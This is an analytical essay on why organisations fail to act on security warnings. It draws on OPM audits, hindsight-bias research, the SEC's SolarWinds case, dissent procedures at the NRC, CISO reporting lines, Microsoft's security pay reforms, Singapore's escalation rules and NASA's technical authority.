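OPM and First American both had deadlines for fixing what auditors found, but nothing happened automatically when a deadline passed. Federal agencies must resolve audit findings within six months, a rule that OPM OIG (2014) repeated to Archuleta in the same month as the advice about shutdowns. Yet a recommendation from November 2009 still appeared in OPM OIG's *Open Recommendations Over Six Months Old as of September 30, 2020*. At First American, the system that recorded the flaw could have alerted the CISO on 12 April that the fix was overdue, and the CISO would then have had to sign for the delay or get the flaw fixed.

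An agency can also clear an audit finding without fixing the problem for good. In 2013 OPM's auditors told the agency to list the money and staff that each repair needed. OPM supplied evidence that it had done so, and the auditors closed the recommendation early in 2014. Later that year the lists were missing again for nine systems. Federal News Network reported that in 2016 OPM tried to clear its backlog of system authorisations with what it called a sprint, and issued 15 of them. GovConWire's *2 Years After Massive Data Breach, OPM Still Has IT Vulnerabilities* (2017) quotes the auditors as saying that the assessors had not had enough accurate information to judge those systems' security.

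In 2014 the auditors checked one completed repair on each of ten OPM systems and found adequate evidence for all ten, so it would be unfair to suggest that OPM routinely closed findings on false pretences. More often, weaknesses never got onto the repair list. Only 29 of the 47 systems had plans that included every known weakness. On the other 18, completing every planned repair would still have left some known weaknesses unfixed.

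OPM's managers also faced no penalty for letting authorisations lapse, and its auditors could only recommend changes, not order them. A shutdown would have harmed retirees and applicants for security clearances more than those managers, so a director was always likely to refuse it. The proposal to include security in managers' performance reviews was more promising, because it would have put pressure on the managers responsible without harming the public. The chief information officer's office said in 2015 that it had introduced this for its own project managers and would extend it to others the next year, but the auditors were still asking for it in 2016.

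Managers can also agree with a finding and then not act on it. OPM wrote that it "concurs" with the recommendation that all its systems have a current authorisation, but it kept extending old authorisations without assessments. The auditors commented that OPM clearly had no intention of addressing the issue. An outright refusal would have been more useful to the auditors, because they could have taken it to the director or to Congress as an open disagreement.

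A warning may lose force when it is repeated for years. A director who reads in 2014 about a weakness that auditors first reported in 2007 can see that the agency has apparently survived it for seven years. OPM's auditors wrote that their recommendations "appeared to garner little attention", since they had to make the same ones every year.

### What drops out of summaries for executives

Executives rarely read test reports. They read summaries of summaries, and each writer has a reason to leave out detail. Suppose a tester discovers that the ticket company, Mira's employer, has the same kind of flaw as First American. The warning might change like this on its way up:

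- The tester's report: "By changing the last digit of a ticket link, I could see another customer's name, address and card receipt. I opened 40 in a minute."
- The security team's log: "Insufficient access control on ticket links. Medium."
- The monthly report to the CISO: "Eleven medium findings, nine on schedule."
- The slide for the board: "Security testing: on track."

Although nobody in this chain has lied, a director who sees the slide finds nothing in it to ask about, and even the CISO cannot tell that one of the eleven findings would let a stranger read every customer's receipts.

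Percentages can mislead in the same way. In 2015 OPM's chief information officer's office said it was proud to have closed 77% of the recommendations made since 2007. The auditors agreed that the number was accurate but said OPM had closed most of those recommendations many years earlier. OPM had closed 43% of the recommendations from the 2013 and 2014 annual audits.

Official grades also lose their caveats as officials pass them upward. Archuleta told Congress that the auditors had removed the "material weakness" label from OPM's security management, which she called encouraging. She did not mention that they had seen only limited tangible improvement, had changed the label largely because of planned hiring, and had threatened to restore it if OPM did not follow through. OPM did make the hires, and the auditors dropped the finding altogether in 2015. The auditors had also chosen the milder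 label themselves, so they were responsible for some of the softening.

After a breach, people tend to describe earlier warnings as stronger than they were. The committee's chairman, Jason Chaffetz, told Archuleta that the inspector general had "recommended shutting it down", but the auditors had only asked her to consider it. It is therefore worth checking a warning's original wording before judging the person who received it.

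Summaries for chief executives have to omit some detail, since no executive can read hundreds of findings. But for the few worst findings, a summary can still include what an attacker could do, how many people it would affect, and how long the organisation has known. For Yahoo in December 2014, two sentences would have been enough: "The hackers who went after 26 users have also copied backups of our user database. We do not yet know how many accounts are in them." An executive who read that would have known that notifying 26 people would not resolve the problem.

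## How much breach investigations can prove

The two sentences that Yahoo's executives needed in December 2014 are easy to write now that everyone knows how much was in the stolen backups. Investigators also have hindsight, because they start from a disaster and search the company's records for a warning that matches it. In a large company they will usually find one, since staff, auditors and testers write thousands. Hardly anyone studies the warnings about weaknesses that no attacker used, or the companies that ignored similar warnings and came to no harm.

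Studying only companies that were breached can make a habit look dangerous when it is merely common. Suppose 90% of companies that suffered a large breach had left a serious warning unanswered. If 90% of all other companies had done the same, an ignored warning would be useless for predicting a breach. The investigations of SingHealth, Equifax and the other breached companies can't show how common ignored warnings are elsewhere, because they didn't examine companies that avoided a large breach.

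### Fischhoff's experiments

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (reprinted 2003), measured how knowing an outcome affects people's judgement. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. They then estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group did not learn the outcome. Fischhoff told each of four other groups that a different one of the four outcomes had happened, so three of those groups believed something false.

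Students who did not know the outcome gave the British a 34% chance of victory on average, while those who believed the British had won gave them 57%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across six versions of the experiment. In all of them, people who believed an outcome had happened rated it as more likely, by an average of 11 percentage points. The effect was stronger for outcomes that had seemed improbable beforehand. A serious breach is improbable at most companies in any given year, so the effect may be especially strong in judgements about breaches.

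Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that the British officers had learnt caution only after sharp defeats. Students who believed the British had won thought this more relevant than students who believed the Gurkhas had won. Similarly, when someone reads old emails after a breach, a message about the server the attackers later used will stand out, though it may have been one of forty messages that arrived that day.

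Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as if they had not known the outcome. This barely helped, as they still rated the reported outcome 9 points more likely than students who had not been told it. In a third experiment, students had to guess the answers of people who really had not known, which is close to what an investigator does when judging a manager's decision. Knowing the outcome again raised their estimates of its likelihood by about 9 points. A committee may therefore be unable to disregard what happened after a decision, even if it promises to.

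FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of attempts to repeat Fischhoff's study, lists one success and two failures. The successful attempt, in 2021, had 890 participants and found a clear effect in a version of the second experiment. Decades of other research have found hindsight bias in many settings, so it is very probably real. But Fischhoff's groups mostly had about 20 students each, who read a paragraph and had nothing at stake. His 11-point result doesn't show how far hindsight would mislead a retired judge who has months to review hundreds of documents.

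Fischhoff acknowledged that changing one's mind after an event can be reasonable. Someone who hears that the Gurkhas won has learnt something about mountain warfare, and a breach is likewise some evidence that a weakness was more dangerous than it looked. But it is a mistake to assume that the people in charge could have known this beforehand.

### Signals and noise before Pearl Harbor

Fischhoff wrote in *Hindsight bias*, an introduction to his papers on the subject, that Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* had strongly influenced his research. Wohlstetter, who worked at the think tank RAND, wanted to explain why the Japanese attack of December 1941 had surprised the United States (RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019)). She drew on the 39 volumes of the congressional hearings held after the war, according to History News Network.

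American officials had plenty of intelligence. Wohlstetter called the reports that pointed to what actually happened "signals", and the mass of reports that pointed elsewhere "noise". She argued that officials could not easily tell them apart at the time. In a passage that Fischhoff quotes, she wrote that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event but "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings" before it.

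This is a good defence for an analyst who misjudges an alert, because a failed login can mean an attack but much more often means that someone has forgotten a password. It is a weaker defence for a manager who has received a tester's report. When a tester shows that anyone can open other customers' documents by changing a link, the manager knows the weakness exists and is uncertain only about whether, and how soon, somebody will exploit it.

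Wohlstetter concluded that people must accept uncertainty and that "our plans must work without" certainty. For a company, this means assuming that analysts will miss some real attacks, and arranging its network so that one missed alert does not let an attacker reach everything.

### What an open warning is worth

Some of the remaining uncertainty about a reported weakness comes from base rates, or how often something happens across all similar cases. A hypothetical firm with 2,000 serious open warnings and a 2% chance each year of a breach costing $700 million would have an expected loss of $14 million a year. If such a breach had an 80% chance of using a flaw someone had already reported, reported flaws would account for $11.2 million of that loss, an average of $5,600 per warning a year.

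Now suppose the firm can rank its warnings well enough to find the 20 that carry half of this risk.

| | Expected yearly loss per warning | Chance that it leads to the breach in a given year |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 2,000 | $5,600 | 1 in 125,000 |
| The 20 most dangerous | $280,000 | 1 in 2,500 |
| The other 1,980 | about $2,800 | about 1 in 250,000 |

If each repair costs $20,000 and lasts a year before the firm replaces the system, fixing everything would cost $40 million to avoid $11.2 million in losses. Fixing the 20 worst would cost $400,000 and avoid $5.6 million. So a manager may well be right to put off an average warning, even though it is officially "serious". But to find those 20, somebody has to read all 2,000. At an hour each, that would take one employee about a year, and a year's salary is small compared with $5.6 million. In this example, the firm can justify leaving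 most warnings open, but it still has good reason to read them all.

It also shows why investigators so often find an ignored warning. If the firm fixes its 20 worst flaws, its chance of a breach falls from 2% a year to 1.2%. If a breach still happens, there is a two in three chance that the attackers used one of the remaining reported flaws. Investigators will then find the report and ask why nobody acted on it, and the firm will look negligent even though it did what it should have done.

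Real firms have to guess at all of these numbers, including the 2% and the 80%, so their ranking may put the warning about the flaw that attackers later use in 900th place. A flaw can also become more dangerous overnight when somebody publishes a way to exploit it, as happened in March 2017 with Struts, which Equifax was running.

The example also treats each warning as separate. Attackers who find one route closed may take another, so fixing the 20 worst flaws might avoid only half the loss the table implies, or $2.8 million, which would still be seven times the cost. But an intruder often needs to exploit several flaws in sequence, and repairing one can make the rest harmless. Hundreds of warnings may also share a single cause, such as a missing inventory, which the firm could fix once.

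If a repair lasts five years instead of one, the average warning represents $28,000 of avoidable loss, and the $20,000 repair is worth making. The $700 million covers only the firm's own losses. If its customers would bear much of the harm, the firm undervalues every repair by using this figure.

### Too many warnings to read

Jay Jacobs and colleagues examined about 76,000 software flaws published between 2009 and 2018 and found evidence that attackers had used roughly 5% of them. The true share is presumably higher, because victims do not notice or report every attack. Even so, a team that treats every published flaw as an emergency will spend most of its time on flaws that attackers do not use. A flaw that attackers have used elsewhere may also be harmless at a company that runs the software on an isolated machine.

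An alert is even less likely to point to a real intrusion. Suppose the ticket company where Mira works gets 300 alerts a day, a load similar to Target's, or about 110,000 a year. Perhaps ten of those come from real intruders. Those ten are easy to identify after a breach, but an analyst who dismissed every alert without looking would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

An analyst who does look at a warning must decide whether to raise the alarm at once or wait for more evidence. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which revisits Pearl Harbor, models this choice. The analyst starts with an estimate of how likely an attack was before any signs appeared, and updates it with each new observation. The decision also depends on how fast the crisis is developing. For a company under attack, waiting an hour might be sensible if a false alarm would shut down its sales, but it could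 be reckless if the intruder could copy the customer database in that time. The percentage of warnings an analyst correctly dismissed doesn't show whether the analyst's mistakes were raising the alarm too soon or waiting too long.

AI has made flaws easier for both companies and attackers to find. Suppose the firm with 2,000 warnings uses AI to search its code, and its list grows to 10,000. If attackers know no more than before, the firm is in no greater danger. The reported flaws might account for 90% of the risk instead of 80%, and the average expected yearly loss per warning would fall from $5,600 to $1,260. But after a breach, investigators would be more likely to find a matching warning, and the firm would look worse because it had searched.

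If attackers run the same search, the yearly chance of a breach also rises, and the firm has less time to repair the flaws at the top of its list. But hurrying is risky too. Suppose installing a patch without proper testing has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $5 million outage, which is an expected cost of $5,000. That is trivial next to a warning worth $280,000, but several times the yearly value of the average warning on the longer list. Faster discovery therefore makes ranking more valuable, and an order to patch everything immediately could do more harm than good.

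### SolarWinds' internal messages in court

The SEC's case against SolarWinds and its CISO, Timothy Brown, is the best-known attempt to use staff warnings as evidence of wrongdoing. SolarWinds had published a "Security Statement" on its website describing its password and access controls. It had also told investors in general terms that hackers might attack it. The SEC argued in its October 2023 *Complaint* that these statements were misleading because Brown and other employees knew of serious deficiencies and had described them in "internal emails, messages, and documents".

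The regulator quoted many internal warnings from SolarWinds. An engineer warned in 2018 that the remote access setup was "not very secure". Brown said in a presentation that the company's critical assets were very vulnerable. A document from September 2020 reported that staff were finding security problems faster than engineers could resolve them. A security team at almost any large company could have written the last one, and people asking for money and staff have a reason to describe a problem forcefully. Knowing that Russian hackers were inside SolarWinds at the time makes these warnings look damning.

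Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case in July 2024. He ruled that the SEC's claims about how SolarWinds had reported the attack relied on "hindsight and speculation", and that the company's earlier warnings to investors had covered the risk adequately. He also rejected the argument that weak cybersecurity broke a law on internal accounting controls, because he read that law as covering financial accounting. Only this last ruling was purely about what a law covers. In the other two, he refused to assume that SolarWinds should have understood in 2020 what became clear later.

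The judge let the SEC continue with its claim about the Security Statement because internal messages appeared to contradict specific things the company had told the public. The SEC would still have had a hard time at trial. According to Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds*, it would have had to show that SolarWinds and Brown had deceived investors knowingly, recklessly or negligently. Brown had not drafted the statement, and the company had published it for customers nearly a year before going public.

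In April 2025 SolarWinds asked the judge to decide the rest of the case without a trial. It argued that the evidence exchanged by the two sides showed it had done what the statement described, and that the SEC now admitted the company had "routinely implemented each of the challenged policies" (MLex's *SolarWinds moves for judgment against US SEC claims over cyberattack* (2025)). This was SolarWinds's description of the SEC's position, and the judge never ruled on it. If that description is accurate, the alarming messages described lapses in controls that mostly existed. An engineer who writes that access is badly managed may mean that nobody manages it or that somebody forgot to close thirty accounts, and a quotation in a complaint is not enough to tell which.

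The SEC opposed the motion in June, according to Winston & Strawn's *SEC and SolarWinds Litigation Dismissed Following Joint Stipulation* (2025). On 2 July the two sides told the court they had agreed in principle to settle. On 20 November they ended the case instead, with the SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025). The SEC cannot bring the same claims again, neither side paid the other's costs, and the defendants gave up any right to sue the agency over the case. The SEC added that its decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. It gave no real reason for the decision, and *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025), by the law firm McGuireWoods, noted that the parties had not addressed what might have changed.

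The way the case ended therefore did not prove the company right or establish how much weight a court should give to such messages. Serrin Turner, who represented SolarWinds, said in an interview published by his firm, Latham & Watkins, that the SEC had treated discussions of risk as admissions of fraud, and that this left security staff afraid of being quoted out of context. He was paid to take that view, but his point about context also applies to investigators with no interest in a lawsuit. An internal warning is good evidence that its author was worried and that its recipients had a chance to know. Test results or login records are better evidence of whether the weakness was as bad as the author thought.

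### When the company tells the story

Without a lawsuit or an inquiry, the public often has only the company's explanation. The journalist Zack Whittaker (2026), in *That company's big hack probably wasn't an employee's fault*, complains that companies blame "human error" alarmingly often. The retailer Marks & Spencer blamed an employee of its outside IT provider for a breach that disrupted its business for weeks. The American hospital group Ascension said a contractor had made an "honest mistake" by installing malicious software. Anthropic, an AI company, blamed human error when it accidentally released some of its source code in 2026.

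Each explanation may be true, but Whittaker objects that the companies leave out why one person's mistake could do so much damage. At Ascension, he points to years of neglected technology and other long-known weaknesses. A company that blames one employee also avoids the question of whether anyone had warned it, as Equifax's chief executive did when he blamed the breach on someone's failure to forward an email.

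Whittaker overcorrects, however. He writes that a security incident is rarely, if ever, an employee's fault, and that if anyone is to blame, it is the person at the top. He too is judging with hindsight. Every company has underspent on something, so a critic who knows how the attackers got in can always find a spending decision to blame. His argument is most convincing where someone had recorded the wider failing before the attack, as Equifax's auditors had.

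### Faults that do not depend on the outcome

Hindsight bias distorts judgements about how likely or obvious something was, but some of the failures in breach reports do not involve such a judgement. A company has failed if nobody opens an audit report, if a server has no owner, or if a deadline it set itself passes without anyone noticing, whether or not a breach follows.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, described such failures in his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, where he treated the difficulty of picking signals out of noise as only part of the explanation for surprise. He wrote that surprise also includes contingencies that "everyone assumes somebody else is taking care of", as well as procrastination (SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018)). He added that people tend to wait for certainty before they act, and that by then it is "usually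 too late".

A practical test is to ask whether a competent outsider, visiting the day before the attack, would have called something a fault. Equifax's "honor system" for patching meets this test, because auditors criticised it two years before the breach. Capita's slow response to alerts also meets it, because the company had been missing its own target for months. It is less clear that the outsider would have faulted Target's analysts for dismissing an alert with a generic name, because they had correctly dismissed many others. Microsoft's decision not to fix its login weakness falls in between. Harris called the weakness dangerous years before the attack, but other researchers who heard about it in 2017 were unimpressed.

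Passing the test shows only that a criticism does not depend on the breach. It does not show that the fault caused the breach or made one much more likely, because an outsider could find dozens of faults at any large company, including many that escape serious harm. The test is often enough for deciding what to repair, since naming an owner for each server takes little effort, but it does not justify claiming that a company would have been safe if it had listened.

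Fischhoff had another reason to focus on such faults, because he thought it "both unfair and self-defeating" to castigate people for mistakes in a fallible system without improving it. If a company fires the analyst who closed the wrong alert, the next analyst will still have just as many alerts to read.

### What a fair comparison would need

To learn whether ignoring warnings leads to breaches, researchers would have to study companies that avoided breaches as well as those that had them. The simplest way would be to recruit several hundred similar companies, copy their lists of open warnings on a fixed date, and wait to see which were breached. At a 2% yearly risk, 500 companies would have about 50 large breaches in five years. This is slow, but researchers would record the warnings before anyone knew the outcome, so hindsight could not affect which ones they included.

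A quicker study would begin with breaches that have already happened. For each breached company, researchers would choose perhaps four others of similar size, in the same business, holding similar data. They would collect all the companies' internal warnings as they stood a month before the breach and remove the names. Reviewers who did not know which company had been breached would then record whether each warning had an owner, how long it had been open, and whether anyone with authority had replied. If the breached companies had handled their warnings no worse than the others, that would weaken the usual claim that ignored warnings explain breaches.

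A simple count of warnings would make careless companies look better, because companies that test their systems more often will have more warnings. The researchers would need to run the same tests at every company, or at least allow for how hard each one had looked. They would also have to allow for how attractive each company was to attackers. Some of the companies that seemed to have escaped a breach might have intruders they had not noticed.

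Comparing warnings within a single company would avoid some of these problems. For example, researchers could check whether Equifax handled the Struts notice worse than its other critical notices that year. If it handled them all the same way, the fault lay in its routine, and it was chance that this notice was the one that led to a breach. Researchers could trace a random sample of warnings that were not followed by a breach, and of alerts that analysts dismissed, as carefully as investigators trace the warning that preceded one.

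Investigators have occasionally made partial comparisons. Senate staff looked at how Equifax's two main competitors had handled the same flaw, and the ICO compared Capita's target for answering alerts with those of 16 other providers. Both comparisons strengthened the criticism, but investigators chose them after the breach, knowing which company had suffered it. A proper study would need confidential records from companies that have not been investigated, and those companies' lawyers would prefer that such records not exist. Insurers may be best placed to get them, since they can ask for a list of open warnings before selling a policy and will later hear about any breaches.

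## Reforms that help technical staff get a hearing, and the evidence for them

Researchers could use the same kind of comparison to test the reforms organisations adopt after a breach, but most reformers have checked only whether they carried out their plans. The reform with the most survey evidence comes from outside cybersecurity. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has let its staff file formal written objections for about fifty years and has repeatedly surveyed them about their experience.

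### Written dissent at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

A right to dissent in writing would have helped Andrew Harris at Microsoft, who could object to the decision on the login weakness but had no way to make anyone give him a reasoned answer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) created its process for written dissent around 1976, apparently because some of its staff were raising technical concerns in public. Employees can now formally refuse to concur with a draft document before a manager signs it. Once the agency has taken a position, employees and contractors can also file a "differing professional opinion" against it on technical, legal or policy grounds, according to an NRC directive.

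*Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), a review for the NRC, described how the agency handled these opinions at the time. A panel of three examined the objection and made a recommendation. A senior manager then decided and gave reasons in writing, and the objector could appeal to the executive director for operations, who runs the agency's staff. The NRC also publishes a summary of each decision.

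In the non-concurrence route, managers must summarise the objection in their own words, and the objector must confirm that the summary is right. A rule like this would help at the ticket company where Mira works, because the tester who could open strangers' receipts would have had to approve the summary "Insufficient access control on ticket links" before it replaced the original report.

Few people use either route. NRC (2014) counted 28 differing professional opinions since 2004, or two to three a year. In 2026 the executive director put the total for both routes at about ten a year or fewer, out of thousands of decisions. A low number could mean that managers settle most disagreements informally or that staff are afraid to file. Harrison's interviewees largely agreed that the number of objections doesn't show whether the process works, because it can rise or fall for good or bad reasons.

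The NRC also surveyed the 12 people who had filed differing professional opinions and still worked there. All nine who replied said management had heard their views, eight felt fairly treated, and seven said the process had added value to the final decision. Six had received an award. These results are encouraging, but the survey left out anyone who had quit, and people who felt punished for objecting were presumably more likely to leave.

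Another survey that year had much worse results. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) reported that three quarters of participants said they had received poor performance reviews after objecting. 63% felt excluded from work activities, 25% thought they had missed a promotion because they objected, and 25% said supervisors or colleagues had verbally abused them. Only 32% said their views were fully considered before the decision.

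This survey seems to have covered people who refused to concur with a draft. They were holding up a document that their own managers wanted to sign, which may be why they fared worse than people who objected after the decision. But some people who objected afterward also believed that the NRC had moved them to another job or marked down their performance, according to an internal study of reprisals released in the agency's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018).

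The NRC's inspector general checked some of the claims about performance reviews in 2010. In several cases the objector had received a lower score in the next rating period. The inspector general could not establish that the objection was the reason, but a manager who wanted to punish someone would be unlikely to record that motive.

### Staff who would not use the process

People who have never objected also form a view of what happens to those who do. In a 1994 survey of all NRC staff, 25% thought the climate for using the process was favourable and 40% thought it was not. Some respondents wrote that filing was "suicidal to your career". A 2000 audit found that this perception remained strong and that cases could last for years (NRC).

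The climate later improved. The share of staff who thought it was safe to speak up rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015. The share who believed people could take the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal rose from 37% in 2002 to 64% in 2015. Nearly all of this improvement came before 2009. The dissent process may have contributed, but it had existed since the 1970s, so something else must have changed too.

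In 2015 about 62% of staff said they would be willing to use one of the two routes and about 15% said they would not. Of the unwilling staff, 82% cited fear of negative consequences, or roughly one in eight of all staff. That is a substantial minority at an agency that publicises the process, trains people to use it and gives awards to some who do.

The agency prohibited reprisals but had no specific procedure for investigating them. Its harassment policy covered race, sex and other protected characteristics, but not harassment for raising a safety concern. A complaint to the inspector general could end up back with the managers it was about. The NRC's enforcement office, which wrote the study, could find only about five reports of reprisal in three years. It suspected that people who had suffered for one complaint were unwilling to make another.

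Utility Dive reported an alarming result from the study: everyone who answered a 2016 survey of people who had filed differing professional opinions felt excluded from work and passed over for advancement. This result deserves less weight because the NRC had blacked out the number of respondents to protect their anonymity, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* pointed out that there might have been only one. The Union, a critic of the NRC, still thought the all-staff surveys showed a serious problem.

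Formal protection failed more plainly among contractors at the US Department of Energy, which uses private companies to run its facilities. Laws and department policies generally required these companies to let staff raise safety concerns without fear. But department officials gave GAO (2016) examples in which intimidation of contractor employees who reported concerns led to little or no action. One subcontractor lost its work after reporting safety concerns. A contractor's employee lost her job, allegedly because she had cooperated with the GAO.

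### Making dissent faster

Harrison collected more than 400 complaints about the NRC's process. Staff who had filed objections worried mostly about whether it reached the right answer, while the managers who decided them worried mostly about the time it took. He recommended keeping the process open to everyone but spending less effort on minor or repeated objections. He also recommended an ombudsman, someone outside the chain of command who helps settle disputes informally. NASA, the FDA and Pfizer all had one. Many of his interviewees suggested this, but he had no measurements of what an ombudsman achieved. He reported that the FDA's staff survey results improved after the agency made differing opinions more visible.

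Former NRC officials were still complaining about delays seven years later. *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025) summarised a workshop with former commissioners, senior managers and a few technical staff. Lutz and Cole worked for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that wants faster reactor licensing, and most participants had been managers. Even so, they wanted to keep the process. A former branch chief said that many significant concerns might have gone unaddressed without it.

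In March 2026 the NRC set much shorter targets for handling differing views (Nuclear News, *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program*, 2026). Non-concurrences had taken 59 business days and should now take 11 to 15. The target for a differing professional opinion fell from 135 business days, which the agency had not always met, to between 11 and 21. The people assigned to a case now work on nothing else until they finish. Two trial non-concurrences took an average of 7.5 days.

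Speed matters to the objector too, since an answer that arrives after a plant has its licence may be useless. But there are only two cases, and how long they took doesn't show whether the answers were any good. The agency also uses a new screening tool to rank each objection by its importance for safety before anyone examines it in depth. This makes sense if the objector and the managers agree on how important the issue is, but they may not. Microsoft's response team settled Harris's report similarly when it decided at the outset that the weakness lay outside its "security boundary". An objector should at least be able to challenge the ranking.

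### A security chief who reports to the board

At Equifax, the head of security was not part of the leadership team that met with the chief executive. New York's financial regulator tries to prevent this by guaranteeing chief information security officers (CISOs) a hearing. Its 2017 cybersecurity rule applies to banks, insurers and other financial companies, which must certify their compliance every year (Jenner & Block's *Fintech Focus*). The regulator tightened the rule in November 2023, and new governance requirements took effect a year later (Quarles' *New York DFS Cybersecurity Regulation Outlines Actions with High ROI*). The CISO must report to the board in writing at least once a year, including on plans to fix serious shortcomings, and must promptly tell the directors or senior executives about major problems. The directors must understand cybersecurity well enough to oversee it.

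The rule has been influential. The SEC and the association of US insurance regulators adopted similar requirements after 2017, according to Paul, Weiss' *NYDFS Finalizes Updates to Part 500 Cybersecurity Regulation*. But a CISO can't report a flaw to the board without knowing about it. The original rule also required an annual report to the board, and First American was already subject to it when the company's own testers found a serious flaw. Its CISO didn't learn of the flaw for more than four months.

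Most CISOs still report to the IT department, whose work they criticise. In a survey described in CSO Online's *It's time to rethink CISO reporting lines* (2026), 64% reported to IT and 11% to the chief executive.

There is some weak evidence that a higher reporting line goes with fewer breaches. Forrester's *Five Reasons Why CISOs Should Report To CEOs* gives figures from a survey of people who make security decisions. Of those aligned with the chief executive, 19% estimated that their organisation had suffered three to five breaches, compared with 29% of those aligned with IT and 27% of those aligned with a risk department. These are people's own estimates, and someone in a weak security team may not know about every breach. Chief executives who want to hear from the CISO directly may also spend more on security, which could explain the difference. The comparison also leaves out organisations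 with fewer than three breaches or more than five.

Academic research is more careful but mostly addresses other questions. *Essays on the Rise of Digital Upper Echelons* (Gao, 2023) studied how reporting lines affected companies' profits. Companies that paid more attention to security had lower operating income, but the link was weaker when the CISO reported to someone outside IT. This suggests that reporting outside IT may make attention to security less harmful to profits, but it doesn't show that this reporting line prevents breaches.

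Gao also looked at how quickly companies disclosed breaches in their SEC filings. Higher pay for technology executives was associated with faster disclosure, and higher pay for other executives with slower disclosure. When the board included directors with cybersecurity experience, the first association was weaker and the second was stronger. Reporting to an expert board may therefore not be enough if the other executives have reasons to keep quiet.

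### Security goals in pay at Microsoft

Former Microsoft employees said their managers earned bonuses and promotions for new features, not repairs. Microsoft has tried to change that through its Secure Future Initiative, which began in November 2023. After the Cyber Safety Review Board criticised the company the following spring, its security chief, Charlie Bell, announced that part of senior leaders' pay would depend on progress towards security goals, and that each product team would get a deputy CISO (SecurityWeek). The deputies sit on a council led by the CISO, giving the CISO a deputy in each major division (SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Names Deputy CISOs, Governance Council to Manage Security Push*). Microsoft also linked ordinary employees' performance reviews to security, according to CIO Dive.

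The two changes address different parts of Harris's problem. An engineer can approach the deputy CISO, who is responsible for security inside the division. The pay rule gives the division's leaders a reason to listen to that deputy.

In the latest results, Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), three of the initiative's objectives had reached their target, three were close and twelve had made significant progress. An earlier progress report listed 28 objectives, so if the list is the same length, about ten had made less progress. Microsoft says in its summary of the report, *Securing our future* (2026), that phishing-resistant login methods now protect 99.97% of its combinations of users and devices. It also says it has shut down 1.4 million unused apps and fixed more than 550,000 serious flaws in open-source software.

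These are real improvements, especially the cleanup of unused apps, which is often put off. But Microsoft can count all of them and had already decided to make them. Harris warned about a weakness that the product team did not want to fix, so fixing it would not have been among anyone's goals. Leaders whose pay depends on a list of milestones might even give less time to a problem that isn't on it.

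Microsoft says it now keeps a central register of security risks, which could provide a better measure. The company could publish how many serious risks on the register are past their deadline, how many of those a named senior executive has accepted, and how often a deputy CISO's objection has delayed a launch. Outsiders could then begin to judge whether Microsoft would respond differently to Harris's warning today.

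### Escalation rules in Singapore

After the 2018 attack on SingHealth, IHiS adopted clearer criteria for escalation, and the inquiry called for a lower reporting threshold so that attempted attacks would also be reported. A new law also required owners of critical computer systems to report incidents to the Cyber Security Agency within a set time.

The Ministry of Health also changed who would receive the reports. It announced a Cyber Defence Group within IHiS, led by someone at about the level of deputy chief executive, to oversee how staff reported and managed incidents. The cluster information security officers, one of whom had shown little concern in 2018, would report directly to the management of their hospital groups and answer to board committees. The ministry also separated the roles of ministry CISO and IHiS director of cybersecurity governance, which one man had held, leaving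 him to oversee his own work.

A deadline only helps once somebody accepts that an incident has begun. The incident response manager at SingHealth could have complied with a one-hour limit without reporting anything, because he did not think he had an incident. The lower threshold is therefore the more important of the two changes, but it will produce more false alarms. If analysts at the ticket company could not quickly explain six of their 300 daily alerts and sent all six to the chief executive, the chief executive would soon start ignoring them.

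The company could instead pass doubts upwards in stages. An analyst who cannot explain an alert within 30 minutes tells the duty manager. If the duty manager has no harmless explanation after two more hours, the CISO gets a call. Nobody has to be sure that an attack is under way, because the lack of an explanation is enough reason to escalate. Perhaps one alert a week would reach the CISO. The duty manager might still invent an explanation to avoid a long night, so someone should check a few of them afterwards.

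When the ministers described these reforms, it was too early for results. They planned for each sector to report its progress to the Cyber Security Agency, with regular updates to ministers (MDDI). These reports could show whether hospitals had adopted the new rules, but not whether warnings reached executives any faster. A surprise drill could measure that if, during the realistic simulations IHiS planned for its incident response staff, an organiser planted signs of an intrusion without telling them and timed how long it took an executive to hear.

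The inquiry also wanted boards and chief executives, not only the CISO and technical staff, to decide how to balance security against cost and smooth operation. Singapore's government made such a decision when it stopped introducing new government systems for two weeks after the attack, while officials checked whether the same hackers had got into other systems.

### An independent technical authority at NASA

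The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of foam had struck its wing at launch. Investigators found that engineers had asked during the flight for pictures of the damage, but the mission's managers had not obtained them. The investigators recommended that NASA create a technical authority to take charge of the technical requirements and approve any exceptions to them. It would have no responsibility for the shuttle's budget or schedule.

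NASA adopted a version of this and, as Harrison noted, still separates technical authority from programme authority. A programme manager decides how to spend the money and when to launch, but cannot waive a technical requirement alone. If the manager and the technical authority disagree, the matter goes to people above both.

NASA's system requires the manager to ask for permission, while the NRC's requires an engineer who disagrees to file an objection and accept the career consequences. If Microsoft had had a rule like NASA's, the product team would have needed a signature before leaving customers exposed, and Harris would not have spent three years looking for someone to listen.

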